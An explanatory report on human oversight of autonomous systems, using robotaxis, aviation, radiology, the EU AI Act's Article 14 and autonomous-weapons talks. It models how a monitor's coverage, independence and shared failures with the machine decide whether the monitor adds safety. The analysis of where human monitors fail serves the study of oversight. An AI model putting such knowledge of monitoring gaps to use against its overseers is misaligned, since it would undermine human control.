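# Human monitors of autonomous systems: the case for keeping them and how far their contribution to safety can be measured

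## What a human monitor does and what "contribution to safety" means

A human monitor watches an automated system and is responsible for noticing trouble and stepping in, even if the system does not ask for help. Pilots do this while an autopilot flies the aircraft, and test drivers do it in cars that steer themselves. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour or use creates a risk, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that oversight can introduce errors. A monitor may therefore make a system safer or more dangerous, and it is not obvious in advance which, or by how much.

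Tesla's robotaxi service is a useful case because it began with a monitor in every car and later removed most of them. The service launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Electrek reports that for the first two months, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with a finger ready to press a button that would stop the car. In June, Futurism described footage of one such monitor intervening. The robotaxi was pulling over to let its passenger out and failed to recognise that a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the car's screen, and the car stopped before it reached the truck.

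If the monitor had not been in the car, there might have been one more low-speed collision. Or the car might have braked by itself a moment later, the truck driver might have seen it, or a remote employee watching through the cameras might have pressed the same button. On another day, the same monitor might have stopped a car in front of traffic for no good reason. Judging what difference the monitor made therefore requires a clear account of the job and of what the monitor is being compared with.

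### Six roles

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the engineer Phil Koopman distinguishes six roles that people play around machines such as autonomous vehicles (AVs). A person can fill each role on site (in or near the machine) or remotely (over a data link).

| Role | What the person does | On site, for a robotaxi | Remote, for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controls at least one part of the motion continuously, such as steering | Drives from inside the car | Drives by teleoperation |
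| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes unprompted | Sits at the controls, ready to brake or steer | Watches by data link with a wheel or a stop button |
| Decider | Answers a question or approves a plan when the system requests it | Confirms a lane change | Says what colour a traffic light is |
| Responder | Deals with an incident that the automation cannot handle | Travels to a stuck or crashed car | Works out how to free a stuck car |
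| Standby | Stays available to take up another role | Waits with a mobile crew | Waits in an operations centre |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, checks and repairs | Works at the depot | Diagnoses a fault after a warning |

A journey may need several people in these roles, although one person may hold more than one of them. The employee who stopped the car behind the UPS truck was an on-site supervisor. If the car had then failed to move on, a remote operator might have driven it away.

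In older terminology, a person is "in the loop" if the system needs their decision before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can override it. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) classifies both kinds of system as semi-autonomous. In Koopman's terms, a decider is in the loop and a supervisor is on it.

### Noticing trouble and answering a question

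The most important distinction for safety is between a supervisor and a decider, or approver. Koopman distinguishes them by who is supposed to notice the problem. A supervisor has to notice it unaided, while an approver need not watch between requests, because the automation has to detect that something is doubtful and send a question.

An approver can prevent harm only in the situations the system asks about. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations, recognises 60 of them as doubtful and asks the approver about each one. An approver who answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly deals with 57. The other 40 situations never reach the approver, so the approver's alertness and training make no difference to them. A supervisor could in principle catch all 100, but has to keep watching through long stretches when nothing happens.

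An approver can also make matters worse, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs the incident from video. An empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then prompted a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car had stopped correctly by itself and the agent's answer set it moving again, but it might not have kept waiting without the agent. The month before, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for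 a software update while the US road safety regulator was examining similar incidents.

The robotaxi industry maintains that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety because they advise the car and do not drive it. Koopman disagrees, arguing that if an assistant's answer changes what the car does, the assistant has influenced safety, and if it changes nothing, there was no point in asking. He adds that judging a traffic light is part of driving. The Austin incident supports him on this point. His argument does not settle whether remote assistants should have the same legal duties as drivers.

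Job titles are a poor guide to what a monitor does. After a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, another remote assistance agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. That agent acted as a responder, while the agent with the same title in the Austin case acted as an approver. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* lists safety drivers, safety operators and remote monitors as terms in use, and notes that frameworks draw the boundaries between such roles differently. Singapore, for instance, separates a safety driver from a safety operator.

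Noticing a problem also does no good unless the monitor can act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that someone who only observes is not an overseer, because an overseer must have the power to change what the system does or what follows from it. The early Tesla monitors had limited power of this kind, since they could stop the car but not steer it. Electrek judged this less safe than having the monitor in the driver's seat, though tolerable at low speed on city streets. When the service expanded to highways on 1 September 2025, Tesla moved the monitor behind the wheel. Without being any better at noticing danger, the monitor could now prevent accidents that a stop button could not, but could also cause new ones by steering badly.

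### The quantity to measure

The human contribution to safety is the system's accident rate without the human minus its accident rate with the human. A positive number means the human prevents more accidents than they cause. Calculating it requires three more concepts.

A hazardous situation is one that the automation creates or misses and that ends in an accident unless someone or something intervenes. The reversing truck was one if neither the car nor the truck driver would have stopped in time. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations that the monitor turns into safe outcomes. To do this, the monitor must notice the danger, choose the right action and carry it out in time, so a monitor who sees every danger but brakes too late has low coverage. A harmful intervention is an action by the monitor that creates danger in a situation the automation would have handled safely, such as braking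 hard on a clear road with a truck close behind.

Take a fleet that meets 100 hazardous situations in a million hours of operation. Its monitors have a coverage of 0.8, and their harmful interventions cause 5 accidents over the same period. Without the monitors there would be 100 accidents. With them, 20 hazardous situations still end badly and the 5 caused accidents come on top, which makes 25. The human contribution is 75 accidents avoided per million hours. In general, with H hazardous situations, coverage c and I accidents caused by intervening:

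human contribution = H − [(1 − c) × H + I] = c × H − I

Under this formula, the number can turn negative even if the monitors perform no worse than before. Suppose engineers improve the automation until it encounters only 4 hazardous situations per million hours. Monitors with the same coverage of 0.8 would then prevent 3.2 accidents. If they still caused 5, the fleet would be safer without them.

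Real examples of human-caused accidents exist, but they need sorting. Electrek (2026) recounts three Tesla crashes with a remote person driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor requested support because the car would not proceed. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator, called in to help with navigation, drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash happened in Houston. A car that refuses to move is a nuisance, and may be a hazard to traffic behind it, but the one in the first crash was not about to hit a fence. The person who hit it, however, was an operator and not the monitor. A service that removed the monitors and kept the remote operators could have had the same crash. (Teleoperation of this kind is unusual: at other companies, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow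 progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains, remote workers typically consult with the driving software and do not drive the cars.)

This is why the human contribution can't be calculated until the alternative is specified. "Without the human" can mean that nobody is watching, that a second machine is watching, or that a person is watching from elsewhere. Suppose the fleet in the example could replace its monitors with an automatic brake that handles 70 of the 100 hazardous situations and causes 2 accidents by braking needlessly. The fleet would then have 32 accidents, compared with 25 with the monitors. The human contribution is therefore 7 fewer accidents relative to the brake, and 75 fewer relative to nobody watching. How well the monitors and the brake would do together depends on whether they tend to miss the same situations.

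When a company says it has taken the monitors out of its cars, they may still be monitoring from somewhere else. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that robotaxis were operating in Austin without safety monitors in the car. That was literally true, but Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'*, pointed to video of chase cars following the robotaxis with the monitors inside. A comparison of crashes before and after that date would have measured the effect of moving the monitors, not of removing them. By August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, judged that the Austin fleet appeared to be driving unsupervised. In September, Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) named the San Francisco Bay Area as the exception, where a monitor still rides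 in the car under California's permit rules.

A count of accidents also gives a scraped fence the same weight as a child's death. Gaube and colleagues rightly include severity in their definition, since a monitor who brakes late may fail to prevent a collision but still make it minor rather than fatal. Analysts can repeat the calculation for deaths or injuries alone, but they will have far fewer events to count.

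### Why the number is hard to obtain

Three difficulties recur whatever the industry or method. The most basic is that a counterfactual accident, one that would have occurred had the human not been there, can only be inferred, because it never happened. The 25 accidents in the example could have come from 100 hazardous situations with a coverage of 0.8 and 5 caused accidents, which is a contribution of 75. They could also have come from 20 hazardous situations, half of them caught, and 15 caused accidents, which is a contribution of minus 5. We cannot tell from the accident record alone which case occurred.

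A count of interventions may be higher or lower than the true number of hazardous situations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines the use of disengagements, events in which the system or the person supervising it switches automated driving off. Some disengagements are unnecessary, because the driver lacked confidence in the car or found the ride uncomfortable, while some dangers are never logged, because neither car nor driver notices them and by luck they cause no harm. Past crash data are also incomplete. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) points out that records of human driving show the situations people get wrong and leave out those they routinely handle well. An automated car might handle every scenario in the crash statistics and still fail in an ordinary one that no analyst thought to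 list.

Accidents are also rare. The research organisation RAND put the US rate for 2013 at 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. Tesla announced in September 2026 that its robotaxis had covered one million miles unsupervised. At the average rates for human drivers, that distance would involve about 0.01 deaths and fewer than one reported injury. A record of no deaths would therefore not show whether removing the monitors had made the cars somewhat safer or several times more dangerous. Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles without a human driver is far more informative, but even over that distance, human drivers would average only about two deaths.

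Finally, the monitor's performance changes when the automation changes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervisors find it harder to keep a car safe as its automation matures. Zhao and colleagues give two likely reasons: drivers of a better system know less about their surroundings, and they trust the car more, so they are slower to believe that they need to step in. Suppose that an update halves the hazardous situations in the example from 100 to 50, while coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The monitors now miss 25 instead of 20, and with the same 5 caused accidents the total rises from 25 to 30, so the fleet is less safe even though the automation has improved. An update can also change the mix of dangers, leaving monitors to handle failures they have never seen. A coverage figure, however carefully measured,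 may therefore not hold after the software changes.

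## The case for an independent human observer, and the case against

Coverage is hard to measure and can change with every software update, so companies and regulators rely mostly on argument to decide whether to keep a monitor. The arguments in favour are strongest for an independent observer, meaning a monitor whose information and judgement do not come from the automated system. Supporters make four claims: designers cannot foresee every failure, people and machines fail in different situations, nobody can demonstrate a machine's safety before it goes into use, and someone must have the authority to stop the machine and be accountable for what it does. A critic who rejects one of these claims may still accept the others.

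### Designers cannot foresee every failure

Designers prepare a machine for the situations they can think of, and they overlook more situations as the machine and its surroundings become more complex. A person can often work out what to do in a situation nobody planned for, so a person who is present should be able to handle some of the cases the machine would get wrong.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), argues that airline crews fill the gaps that designers leave. US aviation regulations let the pilot in command depart from the rules as far as necessary in an emergency that demands immediate action, and crews have saved aircraft by doing things that were not on any checklist.

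Routine flying also departs from the written plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, which compared each aircraft's track with the published arrival procedure. Only 12.4 per cent of the flights stayed within 300 feet of the prescribed altitudes and within a mile of the prescribed route. The analysis could not establish why, though some crews may have been avoiding storms. The figure is good evidence that written procedures describe real flying poorly, but it does not show whether the departures made anyone safer.

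Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, reach a similar view from safety engineering. They argue that even following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, and that only people could supply general intelligence because the machines of their day, around 2009, had none. The second argument is weaker now that AI systems solve problems their developers never anticipated, and improvisation no longer separates people from machines so clearly. But a machine that improvises is also harder for a monitor to follow, and Alexander and colleagues already expected human comprehension to become the limiting factor.

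The main objection is that people may be unable to improvise when automation fails. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) make this argument about warships that largely run themselves, drawing on experience with cars. Automation tends to fail quickly and in complicated, worst-case situations. The person who has to take over may not have followed how the situation developed, may be out of practice, and may face a problem with no established right answer. Frizell and Weir consider human ingenuity essential to keeping complex systems working, but they object that people have to take over in exactly those cases where they are least able to use it.

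They therefore advise against leaving the machine in control for long periods while a person monitors it. For cars, they prefer a planned handover, such as when the car reaches the edge of the area it can handle. On a warship, battle damage can force a handover without warning, so they would avoid even planned handovers where possible. They reason from known human weaknesses and do not measure how often late takeovers fail.

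Alexander and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear and chemical plants, where operators struggle to stay vigilant through quiet periods and then have to intervene without enough understanding or practice. They also distinguish pilots and air traffic controllers, who interact with their systems continually, from someone supervising a drone that flies itself, whose job is more like the plant operator's. The evidence that airline crews improvise well comes from people who are busy with the task, so it may not hold for people who have had nothing to do for three hours.

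### People and machines fail in different situations

A human monitor can make an autonomous system safer if the two miss different hazards. A car's software may fail to recognise a truck that any adult would recognise, while an inattentive human may miss a cyclist that the software detects. If their failures are unrelated, both will rarely fail at once. The size of the benefit depends on how often they fail on the same cases.

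For this to work, the monitor needs independent information, which does not come from the machine's sensors, and independent judgement, which does not rely on the machine's conclusions. A monitor looking through a robotaxi's windscreen has independent information, but one watching the car's camera feed from a desk does not. If mud on the lens hides a cyclist, the software and the remote monitor will both miss the cyclist.

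Many monitors are in the second position, because they see only what the machine's own sensors and displays show them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist then reviews the result. The radiologist has separate training and can disagree with its result, but both will miss a bleed that does not show up on the scan. The highlighting may also draw the radiologist's attention away from the rest of the image. A hospital could protect the radiologist's judgement by asking for a reading before the tool's marks appear, but this would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, and the radiologist would still rely on the same scan as the tool.

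Frizell and Weir point out that when an automated system fails, the operator may first have to find out where the problem is and what kind of help is needed. If the operator can learn this only from the failed system's own displays, they are relying on the system when it is least reliable.

Independent judgement can also do harm. The remote agent in Austin wrongly disagreed with a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus. Whether such disagreements make a system safer depends on whether the person or the car is usually right and on what happens when they disagree. If either can stop the car, a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay, although stopping can itself be dangerous in fast traffic. But if the person can cancel the car's stop, the person's mistakes remove a protection that was working.

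### Nobody can demonstrate safety before use

Serious accidents are too rare for any practical amount of testing to prove that a machine avoids them. The problem persists after a system enters service. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, a safety improvement may take up to six years to show in the accident statistics. By then, thousands of other changes will have obscured its effect. Supporters argue that it is prudent to keep a human observer as a second line of defence until better evidence exists.

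But nobody has demonstrated the monitor's reliability either. An engineer who proposes a backup brake has to say how often it will fail. Alexander and colleagues argue that a person who stands by to intervene is a safety function too, so designers must justify the claim that the person will perform it reliably. In their experience, people discussing autonomous systems often ignore or play down this obligation. They warn against treating "the operator will prevent that" as the answer to every hazard. If a hazard analysis names the same operator as the safeguard against thirty dangers, each entry may look reasonable, but one person may be unable to watch for all thirty at once.

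Having a monitor can also tempt designers to make the system itself less safe. Alexander and colleagues give the example of unmanned vehicles. Because these put no crew at risk, they can have, say, less reliable components and still be as safe overall as an equivalent manned vehicle. Designers can use this advantage only once, but Alexander and colleagues suspect that many people try to use it repeatedly. A company might likewise cite the same monitor to justify a cheaper sensor, then a shorter test programme, then an earlier launch.

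Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism of public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that a nominal overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the overseer seems to take care of the faults. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. He focused on government decisions, in which the overseer typically reviews an algorithm's recommendation. His evidence about human performance therefore applies more directly to approvers than to a test driver ready to brake, though a test driver can just as easily serve as an excuse for poor engineering.

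Alexander and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, first analysing the system without any feature that exists purely for safety, including an operator whose only job is safety. If the machine would be unacceptably dangerous alone, its designers at least learn how much they are asking of the monitor. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the argument from prudence, which then supports adding a monitor only to a machine that engineers have made as safe as they can without one. Even then, the monitor may cause accidents by intervening, and the argument weakens as evidence about the machine accumulates. It is much stronger for Tesla's robotaxis than for Waymo's, which have driven far more miles without a person watching from inside.

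### Someone must be able to stop the machine and answer for it

Existing institutions tend to assume that one person is in charge. Alexander and colleagues name national armed forces and civil aviation, where that person is by default responsible for whatever happens. Keeping a human operator may therefore be legally or politically necessary, whether or not it reduces accidents.

The argument also has a moral version, called meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, responsibility for what an AI system does must ultimately lead back to people. If people kept reasonable control at the critical stages, it is possible to say who should answer for a failure, but this may not be possible if they gave up control. Liu and Xu summarise two conditions for such control set by the philosophers Filippo Santoni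 de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and the person must accept that process as their own. The term still has no agreed definition, and Liu and Xu doubt that lawmakers could apply it directly.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) showed how a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

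Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. The first Tesla monitors could only stop the car, so it would have been unfair to blame one of them for a crash that only steering could have avoided.

This objection is first about fairness, because a monitor might prevent many accidents and still be unfairly blamed for the rest. Misplaced blame can also make a system less safe, because an organisation that has found someone to blame has less reason to look for faults in the system's design. Alexander and colleagues accept a single responsible operator as a practical starting point but warn that it can lead to "one operator, one site of blame" and a poor approach to safety.

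The argument from authority is also not enough to justify a monitor. Someone must be able to stop a fleet of robotaxis and someone must answer for its crashes, but a manager could do both without watching any cars. Supporters still need to show that the person with authority must be watching at the time. This is plausible for a machine that can kill within seconds, provided that the monitor can also react within seconds.

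### Does "human error" show that people should go?

The case for removing people often begins with accident statistics. Safety writers commonly attribute 60 to 80 per cent of accidents to human error, and Holbrook and colleagues put the figure for aviation at up to 80 per cent. They report that Uber reasoned this way in its plan for air taxis, small aircraft that would take off vertically and carry passengers across a city. Uber observed that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. NASA, which had an agreement with Uber to study such services, was also planning for machines to take over tasks from people.

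The conclusion does not follow, because investigators may attribute an accident to human error when the person merely failed to prevent it. In the fleet described earlier, monitors caught 80 of 100 hazardous situations and caused 5 accidents. An investigator could find human error in all 25 of the fleet's accidents, since each involved a monitor who either missed a danger or created one. Yet removing the monitors would increase the number of accidents from 25 to 100.

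The percentage covers only the accidents that happened and leaves out the 80 that the monitors prevented. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a problem from the Second World War, when analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that had returned from missions. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit where the returning ones had no holes had not come back, so the armour belonged in those places rather than where the holes clustered. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they cover the flights that ended badly and omit those that a crew brought home safely.

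Two other figures in the NASA report help show what is missing. A working group on flight deck automation found that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, and the chance of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight is about 2 in 10 million. Ten million flights would therefore include about 2 fatal accidents and 2 million flights with a malfunction. If human error accounts for 80 per cent of the accidents, a machine that made none of the crews' errors would prevent 1.6 accidents. It would lose this gain if one in every 1.25 million flights with a malfunction ended in a fatal accident that a crew would have avoided.

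This calculation shows that the 80 per cent figure cannot settle whether airliners need pilots. The answer depends on how well a machine would handle the cases that crews now resolve. Most malfunctions are presumably minor, and a good machine might handle nearly all of them, so the calculation does not prove that pilots are needed either. Holbrook and colleagues are right that any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft is incomplete if it ignores what people contribute.

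Removing the operator still leaves other people who can make mistakes, because somebody has to design, program and maintain the machine. Alexander and colleagues mention two maintenance errors that led to crashes of unmanned aircraft. Errors in maintenance or software could replace some of the cockpit errors that investigators now find.

A better argument for full autonomy is that once a machine rarely fails, its monitors may cause more accidents than they prevent. Frizell and Weir stress that monitors also get bored and lose practice. A company that wanted to remove its monitors on these grounds would have to compare accident rates with and without them to show that they cause more accidents than they prevent. The share of past accidents that involved human error would not show this.

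### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
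- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy and suited to the context of its use. Article 14 addresses several of the objections above. It requires overseers to have both understanding and power, which should make it harder to use them as scapegoats, and it mentions automation bias, which is one reason their judgement may not be independent.

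But Article 14 sets no minimum coverage, no maximum rate of missed failures and no test that an overseer must pass. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is a much weaker requirement than having to show that they resist it. The law also sets no amount by which oversight must reduce harm.

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Even this rule does not guarantee a particular error rate, because two people who check the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

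Article 14 does not apply yet, either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed it, partly because the technical standards to help companies comply were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation treats some of the most physically dangerous machines separately. Industrial machinery will get equivalent requirements through its own legislation, and the EU only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components for civil aviation.

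Diplomats have been no more exact about autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, agreed on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair presented them at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict.

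The group negotiated over the order of those words. Its earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new version, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the old wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

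The review conference ended on 21 November. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

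BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which attributed to Xi the more general aim that the United States and China should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

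Bessent's formula requires a human to approve an operation at the start, but does not mention a monitor during it. An officer who approved a list of targets drawn up by an AI system, with no other information about the targets, would satisfy the formula. That officer could reject a target that looked wrong on the list, but would have no way to notice an error in the data behind it.

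## What probability theory says about adding a monitor

An officer who has only the machine's data will tend to share the machine's mistakes, and probability theory can show how much this reduces the protection the officer provides. The simplest calculation ignores this and multiplies the two failure probabilities. Suppose a case is one situation that needs a correct response, such as a junction that a car has to cross or a scan that a doctor has to read. If a machine fails in 1 case in 100 and its monitor fails in 1 case in 20, both should fail in 1 case in 2,000. A second monitor of the same quality would lower the figure to 1 in 40,000, and a third to 1 in 800,000. By this calculation, a company could reach any level of safety by hiring more people.

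Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the monitor's gives the rate at which both fail only if the monitor fails as often on the cases the machine gets wrong as on all other cases. This is rarely true. Fog hides a cyclist from both a camera and a driver, and a faint tumour is hard for both software and a radiologist to see.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose that 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and that the machine and the human fail independently within each group. The probability that both fail on a case in a given group is then the product of their failure probabilities for that group.

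| Cases | Share of all cases | Machine fails | Human fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All | 1 | 0.0109 | 0.059 | 0.0050 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by their share of all cases. Multiplying the two overall failure probabilities, 0.0109 and 0.059, gives 0.00064. The true figure is 0.0050, almost eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard cases.

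The human in this example fails on 6 per cent of all cases but on 46 per cent of the cases where the machine fails, because more than nine in ten of the machine's failures are hard cases. A company that tested its monitors on a random sample of cases would find them right 94 per cent of the time. Claiming a coverage of 0.94 on that basis would greatly overstate it, because the monitors would catch only 54 per cent of the machine's failures.

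### The covariance formula

The gap between 0.00064 and 0.0050 has a name in statistics, the covariance of the two failure probabilities. The corrected formula is:

P(both fail) = P(M) × P(H) + covariance

Here P(M) and P(H) are the average failure probabilities of the machine and the human. The covariance is the average, over all cases, of the machine's difference from its average multiplied by the human's difference from theirs. On hard cases the machine is 0.089 above its average and the human is 0.441 above, so the product is 0.039. On easy cases they are 0.0099 and 0.049 below their averages, and multiplying the two negative differences gives a positive product of 0.0005. The weighted average of the two products is 0.0044. Adding it to 0.00064 gives 0.0050, as before.

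The formula follows from the definition of covariance. Let m and h be the two failure probabilities on a particular case. If the two fail independently on that case, they fail together with probability m × h, so the chance of a joint failure on a random case is the average of m × h. The covariance is the average of (m − P(M)) × (h − P(H)), which equals the average of m × h minus P(M) × P(H). Adding P(M) × P(H) to both sides gives the formula.

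If the covariance is positive, human and machine tend to find the same cases hard, and multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates how often both fail. They fail together less often than independence would predict if the covariance is negative, because each is good where the other is weak. Suppose a second person has the same average failure probability as the first, 0.059, but fails on 6.4 per cent of easy cases and only 1 per cent of hard ones. The joint failure probability drops to 0.00016. Halving the first person's failures on every kind of case would have reduced it only to 0.0025. An employer who chose monitors by their average score would therefore prefer the improved first person, although the second would let through far fewer of the machine's failures.

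The idea comes from the engineering of backup equipment. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces it to two models from the 1980s, one for hardware and one for software, and illustrates it with an emergency cooling system that has two identical pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, every pump of that type fails in a tenth of conditions and none fails in the rest. Each pump then fails 10 per cent of the time and so does the pair, so the second pump adds nothing. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail only 1 per cent of the time. Littlewood showed that pumps of different designs would generally do better than identical ones. In theory they could even fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but he thought the negative covariance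 this requires was unlikely in practice.

As with the pumps, the average failure probabilities alone barely limit the probability that the machine and its monitor both fail. In the example with easy and hard cases, the machine fails on 1.09 per cent of cases and the human on 5.9 per cent. Given only those averages, the probability that both fail on the same case could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor catches every machine failure, to 1.09 per cent, if the monitor catches none. Risk analysts often choose a degree of dependence from a short list instead of measuring it, and their choice can affect the result more than either failure probability.

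### How far do people and machines fail together?

The best-known test of independence compared programs rather than human monitors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the experiment, in which Knight and Leveson had different programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

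Two people who use different methods can miss fewer faults together than independence would predict. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved. In the second program, 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the readers missed one fault, and 81 per cent of the readers but only 28 per cent of the testers missed another. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates was −0.038, so one reader and one tester together would leave 17.9 per cent of the faults undetected, compared with 21.7 per cent under independence. Two readers would leave 25.3 per cent, although independence would predict 19.4 per cent.

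In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, so a reader and a tester together would do marginally worse than if they were independent. The two methods therefore complemented each other only on the second program. The students worked alone, and Littlewood and colleagues calculated how pairs would have done, so the figures leave out any gain or loss from working together.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and several image-recognition networks label the same 4,800 images, all with added visual noise. They then estimated the correlation between two labellers' confidence in the possible labels. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This supports the claim that people and machines fail in different situations.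 A person would have been a more independent check on one of these networks than a second network would, though still far from fully independent.

However, independence helps little if the partner is too weak. Pairing a person with AlexNet, an older network, did not always work better than pairing two people. The correlations also cannot be used directly in the covariance formula, because they describe confidence, not the probability of failure. The participants labelled the images without seeing the networks' answers, whereas many monitors see the system's answer before making their own judgement.

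### When the human sees the machine's answer

The covariance formula assumes that on any given case, the human is equally likely to fail whether or not the machine has failed. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines this assumption for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The assumption is plausible for spotting a tumour if the radiologist studies the unmarked X-ray before looking at the software's marks. The tumour then goes unnoticed only if both miss it, and the covariance formula applies.

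Strigini and colleagues doubted that radiologists could be relied on to work this way. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray and the marks together may skim the unmarked areas and overlook a tumour they would have spotted unaided. Spotting a tumour and judging whether it is cancer may also not be separate steps in the radiologist's mind, which makes them hard to measure separately.

Their second model drops the assumption and lets the human's failure probability depend on what the machine did:

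P(system fails) = P(H fails | M works) × P(M works) + P(H fails | M fails) × P(M fails)

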